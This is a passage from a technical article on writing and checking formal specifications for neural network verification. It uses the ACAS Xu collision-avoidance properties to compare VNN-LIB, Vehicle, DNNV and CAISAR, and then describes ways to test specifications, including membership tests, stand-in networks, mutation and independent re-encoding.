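The detection rates are unknown, but the ACAS Xu cases fit this pattern. The added networks changed verdicts, and both the competition organisers and MathWorks explain the change in print. Property 6's distance limit changed no verdict, and MathWorks repeated it without comment. A reader has to compare property 6 with properties 7, 8 and 10 to notice it.

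That kind of comparison is possible only because ACAS Xu is so well documented. Each property has an English description, a definition in physical units and several independent versions. It isn't clear whether these properties are more or less reliable than most. Many people have studied them, which should have removed the worst errors, but many have also copied them, and each copy could introduce new ones. A company's unpublished property, written once in network units, would have had neither the scrutiny nor the copying, and if its distance limit were wrong, there might be no second document to compare it with.

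To count these errors properly, researchers would start with a random sample of property files from real projects. For each file, someone who had not seen it would write down the intended property from the design documents, and a second person would compare the two. The sample would have to include properties that everyone believes to be proved, since unnoticed errors are most likely there.

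## Which errors do higher-level specification languages prevent?

Many errors in VNN-LIB files come from doing by hand what a program could do, such as converting feet to network units, negating a requirement or remembering that X2 is the intruder's heading. In a higher-level specification language, the author writes the property in notation closer to ordinary mathematics, and a compiler translates it into the low-level queries.

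### Property 3 in Vehicle

The listing below shortens the version of property 3 in Vehicle's tutorial and corrects the ownship's speed range from 1,200 to 1,100.

```
type Input  = Tensor Real [5]
type Output = Tensor Real [5]
type UnnormalisedInput = Input

@network
acasXu : Input -> Output

distance = 0
angle = 1
heading = 2
ownSpeed = 3
intruderSpeed = 4
clearOfConflict = 0

pi = 3.141592

lowest : UnnormalisedInput
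lowest = [0, -pi, -pi, 100, 0]

highest : UnnormalisedInput
highest = [60760, pi, pi, 1200, 1200]

means : UnnormalisedInput
means = [19791.091, 0, 0, 650, 600]

ranges : UnnormalisedInput
ranges = [60261, 2 * pi, 2 * pi, 1100, 1200]

normalise : UnnormalisedInput -> Input
normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i - means ! i) / (ranges ! i)

valid : UnnormalisedInput -> Bool
valid x = forall i . lowest ! i <= x ! i <= highest ! i

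minimal : Index 5 -> UnnormalisedInput -> Bool
minimal i x = forall j . i != j =>
  acasXu (normalise x) ! i < acasXu (normalise x) ! j

headOn : UnnormalisedInput -> Bool
headOn x =
  1500 <= x ! distance <= 1800 and
  -0.06 <= x ! angle <= 0.06 and
  x ! heading >= 3.10 and
  x ! ownSpeed >= 980 and
  x ! intruderSpeed >= 960

@property
property3 : Bool
property3 = forall x .
  valid x and headOn x => not (minimal clearOfConflict x)
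```

The last statement is the property itself. For every input x, if x is valid and describes a head-on encounter, then clear of conflict does not have the lowest score. The arrow `=>` means "if … then", and `x ! distance` looks up one element of x. The author states in feet and radians what the network should do, and never writes the negated form that VNN-LIB needs.

Every property in the file can use one function, `normalise`, for the conversion, so the author doesn't have to convert each bound separately. But a wrong constant in `normalise` affects every property that uses it, as the tutorial's 1,200 would.

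A type records what kind of value something is, and a type checker compares the types in a file before any verifier runs. `Tensor Real [5]` is the type of a list of five real numbers. Because the size is part of the type, Vehicle rejects a list of means with only four entries. It also rejects `x ! 5`, because the last element has index 4. In their short paper on the tutorial, Daggitt and colleagues write that the checker also reports inputs and outputs that do not match the network's declared type.

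The compiler also rejects undefined names. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) includes a specification for a network that steers a car in a cross-wind. The specification names the first input `currentPosition` but later looks up `currentSensor`, which is never defined. Compiling the listing as printed would produce an error. In VNN-LIB 1.0, a similar slip might be writing X1 instead of X0, and nothing would flag it because both inputs exist.

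Physical units help most when a property compares two inputs. Suppose an author wants to cover only intruders that are slower than the ownship. In Vehicle, the condition is `x ! intruderSpeed < x ! ownSpeed`. In network units it is tempting to write X4 < X3, but the two speeds have different means and ranges. With the ownship at 320 feet per second and the intruder at 300, the network values are

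> ownship: (320 − 650) / 1,100 = −0.30
>
> intruder: (300 − 600) / 1,200 = −0.25

The intruder is slower but has the higher network value, so the hand-written condition excludes this encounter. The correct condition is 1,200 · X4 + 600 < 1,100 · X3 + 650, which Vehicle's compiler can derive from `normalise`.

### What Vehicle's type checker accepts

`UnnormalisedInput` is only a second name for `Input`. The checker treats them as the same type, so the separate names don't prevent an author from mixing the two scales. If an author writes `acasXu x` instead of `acasXu (normalise x)`, the file passes and the network receives unnormalised values, such as a distance in feet. The checker also accepts `normalise (normalise x)`, which converts every value twice.

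ACAS Xu networks have as many outputs as inputs, so `Input` and `Output` are also the same type. The checker should therefore accept `minimal ownSpeed x`, even though it makes no sense in English, because `ownSpeed` is just the number 3, and output 3 is strong left. The wrong speed range also passes because 1,200 and 1,100 are both real numbers.

The specification also doesn't identify which of the 45 networks it is for. The user names an ONNX file when starting Vehicle, and any network with five inputs and five outputs will fit.

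### The same property in DNNV and CAISAR

DNNV's version of property 3 is a short Python script that converts the bounds before using them. The final statement requires that for every x between the converted bounds, the position of the lowest score is not 0. DNNV negates this statement itself. The script identifies inputs by position instead of name, and a comment gives their order.

Python checks sizes less strictly than Vehicle. The script uses NumPy, a library for arrays of numbers. NumPy raises an error when combining a row of four numbers with a row of five, but it applies a single number to every element of a row. If an author entered only the first range, 60,261, the script would divide all five inputs by it without a warning. The head-on headings would then be close to zero, which to the network means an intruder flying in almost the same direction as the ownship.

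CAISAR uses WhyML, the language of the Why3 platform. The ACAS Xu example from Alberti and colleagues has named inputs and functions that convert values to network units and back. It marks the precondition with `requires` and the requirement with `ensures`. WhyML has types for whole numbers, decimals, vectors and models, but a vector's length is not part of its type, so the specification writer states it as a condition, `has_length i 5`. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that including sizes in the types could prevent common errors that otherwise appear only at run time.

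In return, CAISAR can send one specification to nine verification tools. In 2025, Vehicle's verification route produced queries only for Marabou.

Sources disagree about whether CAISAR specifications can include normalisation. Daggitt and colleagues, in their paper on compilation, say that specifications in DNNV and CAISAR cannot in general include it. This is a fair description of DNNV, whose script converts the bounds and not the variables. But Alberti and colleagues describe CAISAR as accepting normalisation in the specification, although it handles it differently from Vehicle.

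### How Vehicle turns the text into queries

Vehicle's compiler has to remove the "for all" and the author's variables, because the only variables in a VNN-LIB query are the network's inputs and outputs.

The compiler removes the "for all" by negating the property, then moves the "not" inwards until it can be absorbed into the individual comparisons. For example, "not (x ≥ 7 and y < 3)" becomes "x < 7 or y ≥ 3". In property 3, the new "not" cancels the one already in front of `minimal`. The resulting query is a search for a valid head-on encounter in which "clear of conflict" scores lower than each of the other four advisories. Because the compiler does the negation, the author can't mistakenly leave an "or" where an "and" belongs.

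Daggitt and colleagues illustrate the second step with a small example. An author wants to know whether there are two numbers, a₀ and a₁, such that

> a₀ > 0, a₁ > 0 and f(a₀ + a₁, a₀ − a₁) > 0

where f is a network with two inputs and one output. The query can't mention a₀ or a₁, so the compiler starts from what the network receives:

> x₀ = a₀ + a₁
>
> x₁ = a₀ − a₁

Adding the two equations gives 2a₀ = x₀ + x₁, and subtracting them gives 2a₁ = x₀ − x₁. Therefore

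> a₀ = 0.5(x₀ + x₁)
>
> a₁ = 0.5(x₀ − x₁)

The compiler substitutes these into the original conditions. In VNN-LIB 2.0, apart from a line giving the version, the result is

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input x real [2])
  (declare-output y real []))
(assert (> (* 0.5 (+ x[0] x[1])) 0.0))
(assert (> (* 0.5 (- x[0] x[1])) 0.0))
(assert (> y 0.0))
```

If the verifier finds a solution at x₀ = 4 and x₁ = 2, the same equations give a₀ = 3 and a₁ = 1, so Vehicle can report the answer in the author's terms. The version of this query printed in the paper has a misplaced bracket, which leaves a `>` with only one operand. The VNN-LIB 2.0 grammar requires two, so a parser that follows it would reject the file.

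The compiler handles normalisation the same way. It solves the conversion formula for the distance in feet, then rewrites the condition that this distance is at least 1,500 as x₀ ≥ −0.3035, which is the bound in the hand-written file.

The car controller shows how far a query can end up from the text. Its two inputs are the current and previous sensor readings, in metres from the centre of the road. The specification converts each with (x + 4) / 8 and requires, for readings between −3.25 and 3.25,

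> −1.25 < y + 2 · current − previous < 1.25

Vehicle produces two queries, one for each way to break this. Both limit the inputs to between 0.09375 and 0.90625. Since each reading is 8 times the network value minus 4, the violations are

> y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25
>
> y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75

The two limits were symmetrical around zero in the specification but no longer are. Someone deriving these lines by hand could easily omit the shift of 4, and a reviewer who saw only the queries would have trouble noticing the mistake.

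The compiler rejects some properties that mix "for all" and "there exists", such as "for every position of the intruder there is a speed at which the network advises a turn". It also has to solve for the author's variables. With a solver for linear equations, it can handle subtraction and division by constants, but not a network that receives the sine of an angle. When the compiler cannot translate a property, the author gets an error message instead of a wrong query.

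Compilation time is not much of an obstacle. The compiler solves for whole arrays where it can, because the work of solving for each pixel of an image separately can grow with the cube of the number of inputs. Daggitt and colleagues compiled all ten ACAS Xu properties in about half a second. For image-style robustness properties, the time grew in proportion to the number of inputs, up to 6,000.

Compilers can have bugs too, and one bug could affect every property. In their 2025 paper on Vehicle, Daggitt and colleagues report a proof that the translation from the core language into verifier queries is sound. They checked it in Agda, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The later paper on compiling to VNN-LIB 2.0 gives an informal argument for soundness and leaves a full formal proof to future work. Separately, Vehicle's definition models networks as functions on real numbers,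 but deployed networks round their calculations.

Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file with each verdict. If somebody retrains the network and a larger proof still relies on the old verdict, that proof fails. The fingerprint helps catch changes made after verification, but not the choice of a wrong file at the start.

### How CAISAR changes the network instead

CAISAR leaves the bounds in feet and edits the network. An ONNX file describes a network as a graph of operations, and CAISAR can write parts of a specification as extra operations in that graph. For ACAS Xu, it adds operations that pick out each of the five inputs, subtract the mean, divide by the range and join the results into the list that the original network takes as input. The verifier receives a new ONNX file whose inputs are in physical units. The same method lets an author feed one network's output into another,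 which VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot express.

Alberti and colleagues tested this on the ten ACAS Xu properties. They ran each property once with normalised values and once in physical units, with four verifier configurations: Marabou, its Python interface maraboupy, PyRAT and nnenum. Their results, counted by outcome, are:

| Verifier | Scale | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
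| Marabou | Normalised | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Marabou | Physical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| maraboupy | Normalised | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| maraboupy | Physical | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| PyRAT | Normalised | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| PyRAT | Physical | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| nnenum | Normalised | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | Physical | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

A correct translation should not change any verdict. All seven answers that nnenum gave in physical units match its answers in normalised units. Alberti and colleagues trace its three crashes to a known bug in how it reads ONNX files. Marabou failed on every edited network because it doesn't support the operation that joins the inputs.

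PyRAT also gave no contradictory results, but the extra operations slowed it down. Four of its proofs became timeouts, including the one for property 10, which had taken 13 seconds and now exceeded four minutes. Alberti and colleagues explain that verifiers work best on large arrays, whereas CAISAR's edits handle one number at a time. Folding the scaling into the first layer's weights adds no operations, so it might avoid some of the slowdown.

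Maraboupy wrongly reported counterexamples to properties 4, 5 and 9 in physical units, each within about five seconds, although it had proved all three on the normalised scale. It also reported a counterexample to property 10 on both scales, while Marabou, PyRAT and nnenum all proved the normalised version.

### Single and double precision

Alberti and colleagues suspect that a difference in number precision may explain the result on property 10. CAISAR writes specifications in double precision, which stores about sixteen significant digits, while the networks use single precision, which stores about seven. CAISAR's ACAS Xu file gives the mean output score to 50 decimal places. Maraboupy also printed warnings about degraded arithmetic when run on property 10.

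Rounding an input has a tiny effect by itself. Near −0.3, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.00000003 apart, equivalent to 0.002 feet of distance. An error that small could create a false violation only if two scores were almost equal or if the solver magnified it. The solver could plausibly magnify it in physical units, where one set of equations contains distances of 60,000 and angles of 0.06. But maraboupy also failed on the normalised version of property 10, so the change of scale cannot be the whole explanation. Alberti and colleagues found other inconsistencies between Marabou and maraboupy and reported them to the developers, and an ordinary bug may be the cause.

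Running a counterexample through the network usually shows whether it is real, but the answer can be unclear when a score is very close to a limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a constraint by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026, a counterexample's inputs had to meet the file's constraints exactly. If its outputs met their constraints only to within 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not penalise another tool's proof because of it.

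### Verifying an edited file

Editing the network also means that the user verifies a different file from the one they deploy. Daggitt and colleagues object to the common practice of merging several networks into one ONNX file for verification for this reason, and the objection applies to added normalisation too. If CAISAR made a mistake while rewriting the graph, the proof would be about a different network from the one the aircraft uses.

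However, the aircraft's software also normalises its measurements, so CAISAR's edited network is in one way closer to the real system than the original file is. Vehicle leaves the ONNX file unchanged but relies on its compiler to rewrite the bounds correctly. Neither tool checks the code that rescales measurements in flight. If that code uses a range of 1,200 and the specification uses 1,100, a proof from either tool covers the wrong speeds. A developer could deploy CAISAR's edited file, but would then have to remove the old normalisation code so that the system doesn't convert every measurement twice.

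### What does VNN-LIB 2.0 check?

VNN-LIB 2.0 is still a low-level format. The author, or a compiler, has to supply numbers in the network's own units and describe a counterexample. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced it on 14 December 2025, and Roy and colleagues published its theoretical foundations in May 2026. For a network that takes and returns a plain list of five numbers, property 3 would begin

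```
(declare-network acasXu
  (declare-input X float32 [5])
  (declare-output Y float32 [5]))
(assert (>= X[0] -0.3035))
(assert (<= X[0] -0.2986))
```

and would end with comparisons such as `(<= Y[0] Y[1])`.

The checker can compare the rest of the file with the declaration. `X[5]` is an error, as `x ! 5` is in Vehicle. Using 0.5 where the type is a whole number is also an error, as is comparing two different number types. The ONNX file must also have the declared shapes and types. Version 1.0 had no official grammar, and different tools accepted slightly different files.

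The type can also be `real`, which explicitly lets the verifier treat the network's arithmetic as exact. With `float32`, the query is about single-precision arithmetic, including rounding.

Version 2.0 has a formal semantics, which mathematically defines the problem in each file as whether, for the given networks, inputs exist that make every assertion true. If two tools interpret a file differently, their developers can check the definition to see which is right. The definition depends on what each ONNX network computes, but ONNX has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues therefore list exactly what a network format must supply and build their definition on that list. This doesn't give ONNX a formal semantics, but it shows where one would fit into the definition.

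The whole VNN-LIB 2.0 standard is also written in Agda, which checks that the definitions fit together. An error in the printed paper shows why this is useful. The standard uses the keyword `equal-to` for two uses of the same network file and `isomorphic-to` for networks with the same structure but different weights. The printed typing rule for `isomorphic-to` ends with `equal-to`, probably because somebody copied the rule above it. A tool developer would do better to follow the Agda version. However, Agda cannot check whether a consistent definition is the one that users wanted.

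These checks don't cover what the numbers stand for. A bound of 1,500 is a valid `float32` value, even if the correct value for the network is −0.3035. The names in the declaration don't have to match those in the ONNX file, and a network with several inputs receives them in the order of declaration. If the ownship's data and the intruder's data were two separate inputs of the same shape, an author could swap them and the file would still pass. All 45 ACAS Xu networks have the same shapes, so the file would also pass if an author used N(2,3) in place of N(1,7).

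### Use of version 2.0 by late 2026

VNN-LIB 2.0 spread quickly among benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition were available in both versions of VNN-LIB. Of the six in the extended track, four were available only in version 2.0, including two new ACAS Xu benchmarks. Those four contain 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances.

Tool support was further behind. Tools could handle most of the 2.0 files but fell back to version 1.0 for anything they did not support. PyRAT's developers had added support for several networks and inputs in one query, but SobolBox accepted only version 1.0, and Agate used its own parser, which did not yet support strict inequalities. The organisers plan to move fully to version 2.0 in 2027.

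Until then, most benchmarks have two files that should specify the same property. A tool that falls back to the old file loses the new type information. If the properties in the two files differ, tools may verify different ones under the same name. The standard comes with parsers and type checkers, which should make the change easier for developers who use them.

### Could a language check feet and radians?

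None of these languages has types for physical units. Vehicle's core language, as Daggitt and colleagues describe it, has only truth values and arrays of numbers. The CAISAR grammar in Alberti and colleagues' paper has no units, and VNN-LIB 2.0 has only number types and shapes. Vehicle's tutorial gives units in comments, which is how distances in feet came to be labelled "metres".

F#, a general-purpose programming language, already lets programmers attach units to numbers and rejects a program that adds metres to seconds. A similar check for neural network properties would need several things.

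The five ACAS Xu inputs are in feet, radians and feet per second, so each would need a type with the right unit, but an array type such as `Tensor Real [5]` gives all its elements the same type. A language could instead use a record with five named fields, or let the unit depend on the position in the array.

The language would also have to calculate with units. Subtracting a mean in feet from a distance in feet gives feet, and dividing by a range in feet gives a plain number. If the network accepted only normalised numbers, the checker could reject both `acasXu x` and `normalise (normalise x)`. Angles would need special treatment, because radians are plain numbers in standard unit systems, and a checker that followed this convention would accept 178 degrees as 178 radians.

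Making `UnnormalisedInput` a separate type, instead of a second name for `Input`, would be a much smaller change to Vehicle. It would catch missing and double conversions on its own, which would prevent some of the worst scale errors.

The hardest part is finding out the network's real units. An ONNX file can hold free-text notes, but nothing requires it to record that the first input was a distance in feet before scaling. The people who trained the network would have to store the units and scaling constants with it, and the specification language would have to read them from there. Otherwise the specification's author declares the units, and if they wrongly declare metres everywhere, the file will still pass a unit check. Reading the stored constants would also have prevented the tutorial's error in the speed range. A unit check would miss that error because 1,100 and 1,200 are both in feet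 per second.

Even complete unit checking would not catch a mistake in what the writer meant to specify. A heading of at least 3.10 radians has the right unit, size and scale, but it covers only one side of head-on. A readable language may help a person notice this, if people do read it correctly, but the type checker has no separate statement of the correct range to compare it with.

| Error | VNN-LIB 1.0 | VNN-LIB 2.0 | DNNV | CAISAR | Vehicle |
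|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number of inputs, or an index that does not exist | Depends on the tool | Rejected | Sometimes caught at run time | Sometimes caught only at run time | Rejected |
| Requirement negated incorrectly by hand | Passes | Passes | Avoided: the tool negates | Avoided: the tool negates | Avoided: the tool negates |
| Feet given to a network that expects normalised values | Passes | Passes | Passes if the author forgets to convert | Passes if the author leaves out the conversion function | Passes if the author leaves out the conversion function |
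| Existing index with the wrong meaning | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes, but names make it less likely | Passes, but names make it less likely |
| Wrong mean or range | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Wrong unit in a comment | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Wrong network with the right shape | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Correctly written property that nobody intended | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

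## How can a specification be tested?

A type checker can reject a malformed property, but it cannot check whether a well-formed one matches what its author meant. Lahiri (2024) notes in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that no algorithm can ensure this, because people express their intentions in ordinary language. But people can test a specification the way programmers test a program, by giving it cases whose right answers they already know.

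A short script can evaluate a property's precondition and output condition separately, without a verifier. Property 3's precondition takes five measurements and returns true if the property applies to them. The output condition in its VNN-LIB file takes five scores and returns true if they violate the property.

### Does the property cover this encounter?

In a membership test, an expert describes a situation in physical units and says whether the property should cover it. A script then converts the numbers with the aircraft's preprocessing code and compares the result with the bounds in the file.

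Take an intruder 1,600 feet away and straight ahead, with a heading of 3.12 radians and both aircraft flying at 1,000 feet per second. Changing one value at a time gives a small set of tests:

| Encounter | Expert's answer | An error it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| As described | Covered | Bounds left in feet, or a heading bound of 178 |
| Ownship at 1,190 ft/s | Covered | The Vehicle tutorial's speed range of 1,200 |
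| Ownship at 960 ft/s | Not covered | The same speed range |
| Intruder's heading 0 | Not covered | Heading measured from the wrong aircraft |
| Intruder's heading −3.12 | Covered | Only one side of head-on included |
| Distance 5,000 ft | Not covered | No upper limit on distance |

The test script has to use the conversion from the deployed code. With the correct range, a speed of 1,190 becomes 0.491, which is above the tutorial's upper bound of 0.458, so the test fails as it should. If the script used the tutorial's conversion, 1,190 would become 0.45 and the test would wrongly pass.

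The test with a heading of −3.12 fails even on a faithful copy of property 3, because the 2017 definition leaves out negative headings. Someone then has to decide whether to change the definition or the expert's reading of "moving towards the ownship". The expert should give the answers before seeing the file, or they may just repeat its bounds.

Membership tests don't check the outputs, and they can miss errors between the chosen points. For example, the unmodified encounter passes even with the tutorial's incorrect speed range, because 1,000 feet per second is inside both that range and the correct one.

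### Are these scores acceptable?

A verdict test consists of an encounter, a set of scores, and a label of acceptable or unacceptable. If the precondition doesn't cover the encounter, the property should accept any scores. For a covered encounter, six sets of scores test most of property 3's output condition. Each set lists the scores for clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, and strong right, in that order.

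| Scores | Acceptable? | An error it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | No | Reversed comparisons, or clear of conflict numbered 1 |
| 20, 10, 30, 40, 50 | Yes | "Or" for "and", or no comparison with weak left |
| 20, 30, 10, 40, 50 | Yes | No comparison with weak right |
| 20, 30, 40, 10, 50 | Yes | No comparison with strong left |
| 20, 30, 40, 50, 10 | Yes | No comparison with strong right |
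| 10, 10, 30, 40, 50 | No, if the software picks the first of two tied scores | Ties not counted as failures |

The expert should label each score with its advisory's name and let the deployed software put the scores in order. Otherwise the test could repeat the specification's mistake about which output is strong left.

Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, tested program specifications this way. They asked 24 language models to turn descriptions of 40 programs into preconditions and postconditions, written as functions that return true or false. A postcondition corresponds to the requirement in a network property. In one example, a program finds the largest number in a list. A postcondition that only requires the result to be in the list also accepts the smallest number, and a test that supplies a wrong answer exposes this. When they added automatically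 generated tests to their hand-written ones, they found wrong specifications that had passed before. No model got all 40 tasks right.

Testing a specification requires both correct and incorrect outputs. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues wrote 21 tests for ten faulty specifications of a sorting program. Every faulty specification failed at least one test, but neither the tests with correct outputs nor those with incorrect outputs caught all ten on their own. Two tests were so easy that they caught nothing. A good way to choose incorrect outputs is to keep them close to correct ones. In *SpecRL* (2026), a language model proposes outputs that are off by one or at a boundary, and a specification's score is the share of them it rejects.

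Results from general software can be harder to interpret, because checking even one example may require a proof. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested specifications for 164 programming problems, with about 756 correct input-output pairs and 10 wrong ones for each problem. Of the best model's specifications, 100 passed the first correct example, but only 46 passed them all. Many of the failures must have come from the prover, which weakens this result as evidence for using many tests. When the same model tried to prove the examples for 164 specifications written by experts, it succeeded on all of them for only 50 specifications.

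The wrong pairs eliminated none of the 46 specifications. This is weak evidence that the specifications were strict enough, because whenever the model judged that a specification rejected a pair, the procedure relied on that judgment. A network property is easier to test. Checking whether 20 is at most 10, for example, needs no proof, and a failed test always means that the file and the label disagree.

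*IronSpec* also includes a check that takes less effort and needs no examples: it flags inputs and outputs that a specification never constrains. Goldweber and colleagues used it to find five of their ten errors in six published verified systems. The same kind of check would catch an image robustness file that leaves out one class.

### Corner points and random points

If the bounds also exist in physical units, a script can test the conversion without an expert's labels. It converts corners of the physical region with the deployed code and compares the results with the corresponding corners in the file. A region with five inputs has 32 corners, but the script needs only two, one with every input at its lower bound and one with every input at its upper bound, because together they contain all ten bounds. For property 3, the deployed code converts an ownship speed of 1,200 to 0.5, so a file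 containing 0.458 fails the test. Two corners are also enough for an image with 784 pixels, where the region has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, too many to test.

The reviewer can also run all 32 corners of the region, and random points inside it, through the network and look at the actual scores. Like the witness check for vacuity, this can reveal a wrong proof or a reversed output condition.

Sampling over all valid encounters would hardly ever test property 3, because its region is so small. Multiplying the shares of the five input ranges gives

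> 0.0049 × 0.019 × 0.0066 × 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.000000025

or about one encounter in 40 million. Samples are much more useful inside the region and just outside each bound.

Random tests also miss rare failures. If a share p of the region breaks the requirement, n independent samples include at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a thousand samples, that probability is 63 per cent when p is one in a thousand and about 10 per cent when p is one in ten thousand.

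Still, random testing can be very effective against loose specifications. The Proofs and Intuitions blog post *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* reports that it exposed underspecification in 10 per cent of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code generation in the language Lean. A loose specification of such a program often accepts many wrong results, so a random test can easily find one.

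### Networks built to obey or break the requirement

A stand-in network is a small artificial network whose correct verdict is known in advance. The simplest kind has zero weights in its last layer, so the biases alone determine the scores, which are the same for every input. Five such networks cover the five advisories, with each network always giving a different one. For property 3, the network that always advises clear of conflict must fail, and the other four must pass.

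These five runs expose a reversed output condition or a wrong output number. They expose an empty precondition too, because it lets the bad network pass. The runs also test the whole chain of tools, including the script that reports the verdict. If that script treats "sat" as "satisfied", the bad network appears to pass.

Constant networks cannot test where a region begins and ends. For that, a stand-in has to misbehave on one side of a chosen value. For example, this network advises clear of conflict only when the ownship flies faster than 1,160 feet per second, which is 0.4636 in network units:

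> Y0 = 0.4636 − X3
>
> Y1 = Y2 = Y3 = Y4 = 0

At higher speeds Y0 is negative and therefore the lowest score. Property 3 covers speeds up to 1,200, so the correct verdict is sat. With the Vehicle tutorial's conversion, the search stops at 0.4583, where Y0 is still positive, and the verifier returns unsat.

A second network tests the lower bound from outside. It has Y0 = X3 − 0.2909 and all other scores zero, so it advises clear of conflict only below 970 feet per second. It should pass, because property 3 starts at 980. But the tutorial's file starts at 0.275, which is below 0.2909, so the verifier reports a violation. Testing all ten bounds with one network just inside and one just outside each would take 20 networks. None would need a ReLU node, and a verifier should finish each almost instantly.

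The thresholds have to come from the deployed preprocessing, for the same reason as in the membership tests. Stand-ins also test only for mistakes that somebody thought of, and they can't show whether the user later runs the property on the right network.

Other researchers build networks with known answers to test verifiers. Zhou and colleagues trained theirs to behave correctly almost everywhere, so that the planted counterexamples would be hard to find. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known verdicts. On average, the tools got 11 per cent right and 3 per cent wrong, and gave no definite answer on the rest. A network used to test a specification should instead be as easy to verify as possible, so that a surprising verdict suggests an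 error in the property rather than in the verifier.

Ordinary programs can serve as stand-ins too. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) describe a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder. Its specification required only that the answer not be negative. They replaced the program with one that always returns 0, and the verifier accepted it. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462.

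Silva and colleagues produced checkable evidence of this kind for 3,910 specifications in two benchmarks and disagreed with the existing labels on 638 of them. In one benchmark, people had labelled 218 specifications as strong or weak. They got 20 wrong, and 19 of those were weak specifications they had labelled strong.

They call a specification weak if it allows two different outputs for the same input. This definition does not carry over directly to networks, because Property 3 is supposed to allow different outputs, since any of four advisories is acceptable. Testing a network specification therefore requires stand-ins that an expert considers wrong, not just ones that differ from the real network.

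### Changing the specification on purpose

Specification mutation shows whether a set of tests is good enough. A program makes copies of the property, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. If no test fails on a copy, either a test is missing or the change made no difference.

The table lists seven changes to property 3's file and shows how each changed copy does on the membership and verdict tests above, with the disputed heading of −3.12 left out.

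| Change | Effect on the property | Noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum distance from −0.3035 to −0.30 | Weaker | Yes, by the encounter at 1,600 ft |
| Raise the maximum distance from −0.2986 to −0.25 | Stronger | No |
| Drop the minimum intruder speed | Stronger | No |
| Drop the comparison with strong left | Stronger | Yes, by the scores 20, 30, 40, 10, 50 |
| Flip the comparison with strong left | Different requirement | Yes, by the scores 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
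| Swap X1 and X2 | Different region | Yes, by the first encounter |
| Swap X3 and X4 | None | No |

The new maximum distance is about 4,726 feet, so a test at 1,900 feet would detect the change, but the test at 5,000 feet is too far away to do so. The tests also need to include an intruder slower than 960 feet per second. No test can detect a swap of X3 and X4 in network units, because both speeds run from 0.3 to 0.5 and the swap doesn't change the file's meaning. In physical units, the same swap would exchange the limits of 980 and 960 and change the property.

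Reviewers can also run the verifier on the copies. If it has proved the original property, it will also prove any weaker copy, so that result gives no information. Stronger copies are more useful. If the verifier proves property 3 without any minimum intruder speed, the author should ask why the property has one. If it finds a counterexample, the reviewer gets a concrete case just outside what the proof covers and can judge whether the property should have covered it.

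Goldweber and colleagues automated this for specifications in the language Dafny. Their tool discards changes that make a specification weaker, equivalent or vacuous, then reruns the full proof with each remaining change. The changes that still passed led them to errors in two real systems. One was a file server whose specification would have allowed a program that always answered certain requests with an error. Finding that mistake took one to two hours, including time to understand the system.

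Of the 61 surviving changes reported, 13 were false alarms, all of them among the 25 changes from real systems. The other 36 came from small examples, nearly all with known errors, so the overall figure makes the method look more precise than it was on real software. If these systems are typical, someone who uses mutation on a reasonably good specification should expect to dismiss about half of the surviving changes.

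A mutation tool can also change the program and leave the specification alone. *Towards Strengthening Formal Specifications with Mutation Model Checking* (Cordy, Lazreg and colleagues) found that specifications detected only 40 per cent of randomly altered models in one case study and 60 per cent in another. In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) applied 40 kinds of change to 794 Dafny programs. They examined some of the undetected changes and found five weak specifications. Silva and colleagues later combined MutDafny with generated inputs and automatically confirmed 3,055 of the 3,323 weak specifications in their collection. The search missed the other 268, so a specification that passes this test may still be too loose.

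Errors can also hide each other. In a protocol for reaching agreement among computers, Goldweber and colleagues found three mistakes in the description of what a dishonest computer could do. Two gave it impossible powers, and one left out a realistic power. The safety proof passed with all three mistakes but failed once they added the missing power.

How long mutation takes depends mainly on the proof. That protocol needed between 80 minutes and nearly three hours for each mutated part, on a cluster of 21 servers. Some verifiers can check Property 3 in a few seconds, so trying dozens of changes is practical. For an image network that takes an hour per query, it may be better to use mutation only to improve the example tests, which don't call the verifier.

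### Two people write the same property

In independent re-encoding, two people separately write the property from the same requirement. A solver then looks for an input that one version covers and the other does not.

Suppose two engineers write property 3 and produce boxes that differ only in the ownship's speed:

| Input | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | −0.3035 to −0.2986 | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
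| Angle to intruder | −0.0095 to 0.0095 | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| Intruder's heading | 0.4934 to 0.5 | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| Ownship's speed | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.275 to 0.4583 |
| Intruder's speed | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

To find an input in A's box but outside B's, the solver needs all of A's bounds to hold and at least one of B's to fail. Only the speed bounds can fail, so the query comes down to

```
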